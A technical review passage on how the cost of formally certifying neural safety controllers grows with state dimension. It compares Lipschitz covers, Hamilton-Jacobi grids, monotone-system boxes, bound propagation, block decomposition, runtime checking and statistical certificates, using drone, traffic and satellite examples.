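If this number is positive, the recorded controls take every state in the ball safely to the target. A second method replaces the growing balls with tighter convex sets and finds the worst case for each constraint by second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation. It takes longer but can certify more states. The computation required by either method grows only polynomially with n and T.

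In the drone race, the state consists of three position and three velocity coordinates for each of two drones. The controlled drone starts behind and must overtake the other on the way to a gate with a radius of 0.3 metres, without entering the air disturbed by the other's propellers. It can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis. The other drone flies to the gate under a known controller, but its acceleration can differ from the prediction by up to 0.1 m/s². In the highway simulation, a car overtakes another while avoiding an oncoming third car. The race simulation covered 15 steps and the highway simulation 30.

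The next table gives the fraction of simulated runs that reached the target safely under random disturbances. The certified states come from the second method.

| Task and starting states | Policy of Li and colleagues | Best competing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drone race, positive learned value | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| Drone race, certified | 100% | 99.5% |
| Highway, positive learned value | 99.2% | 95.7% |
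| Highway, certified | 100% | 94.5% |

Certification removed the starting states from which the policy failed. The perfect scores are consistent with the theorem but test it only weakly, because random disturbances are rarely the worst possible ones. The proof applies to the recorded sequence of controls, but a policy that reacts to disturbances may choose different controls.

Li and colleagues then flew real drones from 50 starting states in the certified set, and the controlled drone overtook the other every time, excluding a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries or to natural light interfering with the position sensors. If the 50 runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5.8% when the equipment works properly.

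### How many balls would the whole region need?

Each fast certificate covers only a small ball, so the number of balls needed to cover a region still grows exponentially with the state dimension n, even though the computation for each ball is polynomial in n. In the drone race, Li and colleagues used a Euclidean radius of 0.1 across all twelve coordinates, with positions in metres and velocities in metres per second.

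Suppose each coordinate varies over a range of length 1. A cubic grid would need 18^12 balls, or about 1.2 × 10^15. At ten per second, certifying them would take 3.7 million years. The volume bound shows that any arrangement would need at least 750 billion balls, which would take about 2,400 years. Each ball can be certified independently, so a thousand computers would reduce these times to 3,700 and 2.4 years.

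Far fewer balls would be needed if they were larger, but the task limits their size. If the drone starts further to one side and uses the same controls, it ends up further to that side by the same distance. The target is 0.6 metres wide, so no ball with a radius above 0.3 can pass. At a radius of 0.3, the volume bound would fall by a factor of 3^12, from 2,400 years to 39 hours. The largest usable radius is smaller still, because a ball also contains different starting velocities, which make the trajectories drift apart.

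A cover needs far fewer balls if most of the coordinates stay fixed. The table is for a cubic grid of balls with radius 0.1, where some coordinates vary over a unit range and the others are known exactly.

| Coordinates that vary | Balls | Time at 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 6 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 4.8 million | 5.6 days |
| 8 | 2.6 billion | 8.1 years |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 3.7 million years |

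The published drone results concern the smaller kind of region. Li and colleagues plot the certified set against the controlled drone's horizontal position, and the two real flights they illustrate start from states that differ only in that position. They describe covering an area near the gate but don't report how many balls they used. One hundred balls with centres 0.1 metres apart would cover a square metre of starting positions in ten seconds. They would also cover states whose other ten coordinates differ from their fixed values by up to 0.07 in Euclidean distance. However, their combined volume would be at most 1.3 × 10^−10 of the twelve-dimensional unit cube.

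Li and colleagues also timed both methods on 10,000 random states and used 10,000 random samples to estimate the volume of the certified set. Sampling this way can estimate the fraction of states that would pass the test, but it doesn't certify the states in between, because 10,000 balls of this size fill at most about a hundred-millionth of the unit cube.

A drone in flight does not need a cover of the whole region, because it can certify the ball around its current state. A ten-minute flight at ten checks per second takes 6,000 balls in any dimension, and the radius of 0.1 allows for errors in measuring the state. However, the engineer cannot guarantee before take-off that every check will pass. If one fails, the drone needs a fallback, such as an earlier sequence of controls that passed its check and still applies.

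### Comparison with Hamilton-Jacobi grids

Hamilton-Jacobi solvers face a similar limit. They compute V on a grid by solving the differential equation it satisfies. According to Wang and colleagues, an ordinary computer can handle up to six state dimensions, and going further usually requires a system with special structure the solver can exploit.

Their model car has n = 5, and its grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 nodes, or about 159 million. At eight bytes per node, one copy of V takes 1.3 gigabytes. The geometric mean is about 44 nodes per axis. A sixth axis of that size would raise the memory to 56 gigabytes, and a seventh to 2.5 terabytes. The solver must keep all these values in memory because it updates each node from its neighbours. Finer grids also require shorter time steps, so halving the spacing in five dimensions multiplies the work by about 64 instead of 32.

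The solver can use such a coarse grid because its method doesn't require a guarantee for the states between the nodes. Its solution approaches the true V as the spacing shrinks, but it gives no bound on the error for a particular grid. A Lipschitz certificate on the same grid would need a large margin. If the grid spans exactly the permitted ranges, the values at the nodes are exact, and V has a slope of at most 1 along each axis, then V could differ from its value at the nearest node by up to 0.22, the sum of half the spacing along each of the five axes. V itself is at most 0.7 anywhere, because the car's speed is always within 0.7 metres per second of one of its limits. Reducing the required margin to 0.05 would take a grid 4.3 times finer along every axis, with about 245 billion nodes.

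## What makes certification possible in higher dimensions?

Certification in higher dimensions requires either a weaker guarantee or more knowledge of the system than sampled values and a Lipschitz constant. The black-box lower bound holds because V could dip below zero in any gap between the samples. An engineer can rule out many of these dips by knowing that the dynamics preserve an order, reading the network's weights, or splitting the system into blocks. Otherwise, the engineer can certify a smaller region or accept some chance of error.

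### Systems that preserve an order

In a *monotone* system, raising a coordinate of the current state never lowers any coordinate of the next state. Formally, f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y, where f(x) is the state that follows x, and x ≤ y means that no coordinate of x exceeds the same coordinate of y. Motorway traffic is a standard example, because in the usual model extra cars on one segment never reduce the number on any segment a moment later.

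Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certify such systems without a Lipschitz constant. They use a barrier function B that never rises when a coordinate of the state rises. (Their paper has the opposite sign.) B must be zero or more at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and B(f(x)) must be zero or more wherever B(x) is. They divide the state space into boxes. If a is the lowest corner of a box and b the highest, then a ≤ x ≤ b for every state x in the box, and checks at these two corners are enough:

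- If the box contains starting states, check that B(b) ≥ 0. Then B(x) ≥ B(b) ≥ 0 throughout the box.
- If it contains unsafe states, check that B(a) < 0. Then B(x) ≤ B(a) < 0 throughout the box.
- For every box with B(a) ≥ 0, check that B(f(b)) ≥ 0. Since f(x) ≤ f(b), this gives B(f(x)) ≥ B(f(b)) ≥ 0. Boxes with B(a) < 0 need no check, because B is negative everywhere in them.

A Lipschitz check has to allow for the function falling by L times the box's radius, so large boxes fail the check. The corner checks have no such term and use two of the box's 2^n corners.

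The method assumes the unsafe set is *upper closed*, meaning every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. Under that assumption, a monotone system is safe exactly when a barrier function of this kind exists. For a safe system, one such function B equals 1 on the set of all reachable states and all states below them, and −1 elsewhere. This set contains no unsafe state, because any reachable state above an unsafe one would also be unsafe, and a safe system cannot reach an unsafe state. The system also never leaves the set, since if x ≤ y and y is reachable, then f(x) ≤ f(y) and f(y) is reachable too.

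Even when a certificate exists, proving its conditions may take more than a few large boxes. In a traffic model with two road segments, four boxes failed because one step is too short for congestion to clear from the most crowded corner. Alavi and colleagues therefore used a condition that spans K steps, so that B has to be nonnegative at a state only if it was nonnegative at all K states before it. With K = 100, the same four boxes gave a proof in 0.05 seconds. With K = 1, the program had to refine the partition to 103,000 boxes, or about 320 per axis. At that resolution, a road with six segments would need about 10^15 boxes.

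With long horizons, the method reached far higher dimensions than any Lipschitz cover.

| System | n | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 100 | 2 | 107 | 10 s |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Coupled oscillators on a power-grid network | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |

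Alavi and colleagues compared the new method with FOSSIL and a Lipschitz-based method. On the population model with n = 2, FOSSIL took 48 seconds and 1,000 samples, the Lipschitz method took 86 seconds and a million samples, and the new method took 5 seconds and 9 samples. From three dimensions upwards, neither of the other methods found a certificate within 12 hours, and the Lipschitz method ran out of memory at n = 50. Neither of them exploits monotonicity, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of knowing that the system is monotone.

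Every sample count in the table equals n + 3K + 1. The term 3K + 1 corresponds to three simulated trajectories of K states and one further step. The other n samples are the lowest corners of the boxes that cover the unsafe set, one for each coordinate that could exceed its limit. The proof therefore amounts to simulating the system from a few extreme states and using the order to extend the result to all other states.

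The largest benchmark is an easy control problem. Each oscillator has a phase that must stay below π/8 and an input that can push the phase down. If every input stays at its minimum, the largest phase falls at every step until it reaches zero. A constant controller is therefore safe, and B can be π/8 minus the largest phase. The result shows that the method scales to 13,659 states, but not that it can solve a hard problem of that size.

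### When do a few boxes suffice?

Alavi and colleagues prove that their control algorithm needs at most on the order of n simulator queries, under two main conditions. The number of boxes must not depend on n, and the refinement must shrink boxes without splitting them. Shrinking works because B never increases along any axis. If B is negative at a point on an edge from the lowest corner, it is negative everywhere in the box beyond that point, so the algorithm can cut that part off. The algorithm also caps the number of training rounds. The theorem does not guarantee success, because a run can end without a certificate.

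The number of boxes needed to cover the unsafe set depends heavily on the set's shape. When each coordinate has its own limit, n boxes are enough. But a limit on the total of the coordinates, such as the number of cars on the whole road, can require exponentially many boxes, even though the unsafe set is still upper closed.

For example, let the state space be the n-dimensional unit cube with n even. A state is unsafe if its coordinates add up to n/2 or more, and the system may start from any state whose total is at most n/2 − 1. The corners of the cube with exactly n/2 coordinates equal to 1 are therefore unsafe. If one box contained two of them, its lowest corner would have a total of at most n/2 − 1. That corner would be a starting state, where B has to be zero or more, so the check for unsafe boxes would fail. Each of these unsafe corners therefore needs its own box, which makes 924 boxes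 at n = 12, 184,756 at n = 20 and about 10^29 at n = 100.

Many safety problems also have unsafe sets that are not upper closed. For example, a vehicle can be safe on the far side of an obstacle in the plane. The corner checks would still be valid, but B would have to be negative at every state above an unsafe one, so the certificate would exclude all the safe states above and to the right of the obstacle.

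Systems that are not monotone need an *embedding* in a larger monotone system. According to Alavi and colleagues, any system can be embedded this way, but they don't test an embedded system or estimate how much extra work this takes. The usual construction tracks a box that contains the state, using 2n coordinates for the box's upper and lower bounds along each axis. It is monotone because a wider box now never leads to a narrower box later. It can also handle two-sided limits, since "the upper bound is too high or the lower bound is too low" is an upper-closed condition in the new order.

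If the number of queries is linear in n, doubling n only doubles the queries, but the boxes can become far too large. Suppose each step rotates the state of a two-dimensional system by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. The smallest upright box around a rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square, so the tracked box grows by a factor of 0.9·√2 ≈ 1.27 per step. After ten steps it is 11 times as wide as at the start, although every trajectory has moved 65% closer to rest. Starting with boxes 11 times narrower would compensate for this, but in n dimensions that takes 11^n times as many boxes.

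### Reading the network's weights

A neural network's weights determine how its output varies between samples. The interval bounds described earlier use the weights but treat the hidden units as independent. *Bound propagation* instead expresses each unit's limits as linear functions of the network's input, which preserves cancellations between units.

For each ReLU unit, the program first finds the range from l to u of its input z over the cell. If l is positive, the output is z, and if u is negative, the output is zero. Otherwise the output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above any line cz with c between 0 and 1. Combining these lines layer by layer gives one linear function above the network's output and one below it. Over a box, a linear function reaches its minimum and maximum at known corners, so the final bounds are easy to compute.

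The toy network from the section on Lipschitz constants, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁), illustrates the difference. Both cells in the table extend 0.1 from their centres along each axis.

| Centre of the cell | True range of f | Linear bounds | Lipschitz bounds | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), both units active | 3.7 to 4.3 | 3.7 to 4.3 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 3.1 to 4.9 |
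| (1, 1), second unit switches | 2.7 to 3.5 | 2.7 to 3.5 | 2.4 to 3.6 | 2.5 to 3.9 |

In the second cell, the input to the second unit ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so its output is at most 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1. Adding twice this bound to 4x₁ − x₂ gives 3x₁ + 0.2, which is at most 3.5. The bounds are exact here, but in deeper networks the errors from units whose inputs can change sign usually accumulate.

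A verifier combines these bounds with *branch and bound*, which is adaptive refinement with a different test for each cell. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) verify barrier functions this way in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*. For each cell, they bound the network, its gradient and the dynamics separately, then take the worst combination. The result is looser than necessary because all three depend on the same state, but smaller cells reduce the error. On an inverted pendulum, training and verification together took 20 minutes, with each verification taking about 16 seconds. A symbolic solver failed to certify a network for the same task in 89 minutes. They tested systems with n = 2 and n = 4, and state that time and memory still grow exponentially with the state dimension.

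More recently, *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* made the bounds part of training. The program pushes whole sets of states through the network and penalises any violation that the bounds cannot exclude, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier function is valid. The slack condition only has to hold on the surface where B = 0. To enclose this surface, the program splits the state space into small pieces and discards every piece that provably contains no zero of B. The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state dimensions, and the table gives average times for some of them.

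| Dynamics | n | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s |
| Non-polynomial | 3 | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Non-polynomial | 7 | 0.6 s | 1.0 s |
| Non-polynomial | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |

The slowest of the 13 benchmarks has only two dimensions, so on these problems the form of the dynamics matters more than n. The paper attributes the method's scalability to its polynomial complexity, but that complexity is for a single training step with a given number of pieces. As in adaptive refinement, the number of pieces can still grow exponentially with n. The short runtimes suggest that these benchmarks needed only a few large pieces, while harder problems may need more and smaller ones.

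Other experiments have run into difficulty at much lower dimensions. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system can take more than two hours with mixed-integer programming, an exact method that searches over which units are active.

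Another exact approach relies on a ReLU network being linear on each of many polyhedral regions. Ren, Xue and colleagues prove in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that checking each region crossed by the surface B = 0 is enough. If B has gradient w in a region, then w·f(x) must be zero or more at every point of the surface in that region, where f(x) is now the rate of change of the state. An earlier exact method also had to check every combination of regions that meet on the surface, which can mean 2^k − 1 checks where k regions meet. The new condition needs at most k. It is necessary as well as sufficient, so it can also prove that a barrier function is invalid. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units in the network.

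### Splitting the system into blocks

If a system consists of two parts that barely affect each other, the engineer can certify each part separately. Suppose the state consists of two blocks, y and z, which change at each step according to

y → f(y) + p(z) and z → g(z) + r(y),

where p and r describe the coupling. Each block has its own barrier function, B₁(y) and B₂(z). Suppose no coordinate of p(z) exceeds D in size while B₂(z) ≥ 0, and the same holds for r(y) while B₁(y) ≥ 0. The certificate for y can then treat p as an unknown disturbance of size at most D.

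Let L_B be the Lipschitz constant of B₁ and L that of B₁(f(y)), both in the max norm. A sample yᵢ covers a radius of ε if

B₁(f(yᵢ)) ≥ Lε + L_B·D.

If every sample passes, then from any state where B₁ and B₂ are both nonnegative, B₁ is still nonnegative one step later. The same argument applies to B₂, so if both start nonnegative, they stay nonnegative at every later step.

Suppose that n = 12, each block has six coordinates with a range of 1, L = L_B = 1, and the sampled values are just above 0.1. A single cover of all twelve dimensions with the same margin and constant needs 5^12, or about 244 million, samples. The next table gives the total for two separate covers.

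| Coupling D | Margin left for the cover | Points per axis | Samples for both blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 31,250 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 2 million |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 | 488 million |
| 0.1 | 0 | – | no cover is fine enough |

Without coupling, splitting the system in two reduces the number of samples from 5^12 to 2·5^6. If coupling uses up half of the margin, splitting still reduces the number more than a hundredfold. If it uses up more than about 77%, the two small covers need more samples than the single large one. The single cover does not lose this margin because it samples the effect of z on y directly.

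Splitting also restricts the shape of the certified set. The set contains every combination of a certified y with a certified z, so the range allowed for one cannot depend on the value of the other. If a car's position is in one block and its speed in the other, the set must exclude either high speeds at every position or all positions from which a fast car could not stop. Coordinates whose safe values depend on each other in this way should be in the same block.

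Constraints can connect blocks whose dynamics are independent. In Li and colleagues' drone race, one drone must stay out of the air that the other disturbs, so the two drones cannot be treated as separate blocks. Yang and colleagues say that decomposition has accelerated Hamilton-Jacobi solvers only in special cases.

### Checking only where the system goes

A running system visits a tiny part of its state space. Li and colleagues use this by certifying a ball around the current state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) compares the work of checking a trajectory with that of checking a whole region. Checking a certificate to a precision c requires points about c/L apart. That takes about (L/c)^n points for the n-dimensional unit cube, but about L/c for a trajectory of length one. With L/c = 10 and n = 6, the cube needs a million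 checks and the trajectory needs ten.

These counts assume the trajectory is known in advance. In practice, the program has to check every state the system could reach in the near future, and these states form an n-dimensional region. If the region is 0.2 wide along each axis, with L/c = 10 and n = 6, it contains 2^6 = 64 cells. Looking further ahead might double its width, which would raise the number to 4,096. The exponent is still n, so the method is practical only while the region is small.

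The program also has to finish each check in time. Suppose it observes the state every Δ seconds, and a fallback controller needs h seconds to bring the system to safety. A check that begins now can take up to Δ seconds, and the next one finishes up to 2Δ seconds from now. The current result must remain valid until then and leave h seconds for the fallback, so each check must look 2Δ + h seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a program that does this, and always finishes each check within Δ seconds, warns before the system enters a region where the certificate is invalid.

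The method was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another one, with n = 6 and Δ = 0.1 seconds. The certificates were ReLU barrier functions, and the program checked their reachable linear regions instead of a grid. For comparison, SEEV, an exact verifier, took 50 seconds to check the entire state space for a network with two layers of eight units and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It did not finish within two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 units. The runtime checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when they looked 200 steps ahead. This average is well below Δ, but it does not establish that every check finished within Δ, as the theorem requires.

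The program found violations of the eight-layer network's certificate in 5 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead and in 164 when it looked 200 steps ahead. A violation means the certificate is invalid somewhere the satellite could reach, though it may never go there. A long horizon can therefore trigger the fallback unnecessarily, while a short one may leave the fallback too little time. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that near the edge of the certified set, the program may have to check many regions at once, and the fallback may come too late.

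### Accepting a statistical answer

Statistical certificates avoid a full cover by estimating the worst value in the region from a limited number of searches. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, apply this to a Lyapunov function, which must fall everywhere outside a small region around rest that they certify separately. Their program runs batches of random searches for the states where the function falls most slowly and keeps the worst result from each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite endpoint to these results, and accepts the region if an upper confidence bound on the endpoint still corresponds to a fall. The procedure accepted a system with n = 500 within ten minutes at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, while the best exact method in the comparison stopped at n = 20. However, the system was linear, and linear algebra can find and check a quadratic Lyapunov function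 for a stable linear system of that size in seconds. The confidence level also depends on the searches having explored the region properly, which Zanotta and colleagues say a finite run cannot generally establish. If the function rises only in a small area that no search enters, the fitted distribution will not reflect it. The endpoint is also hard to estimate in high dimensions. For a quadratic peak, their theorem gives the distribution a shape parameter of −2/n, or −0.004 at n = 500, which puts the endpoint 250 scale units beyond the centre of the fitted distribution. An estimate of −0.008 would halve that distance, so a small error in the shape parameter can decide whether the program accepts the region.
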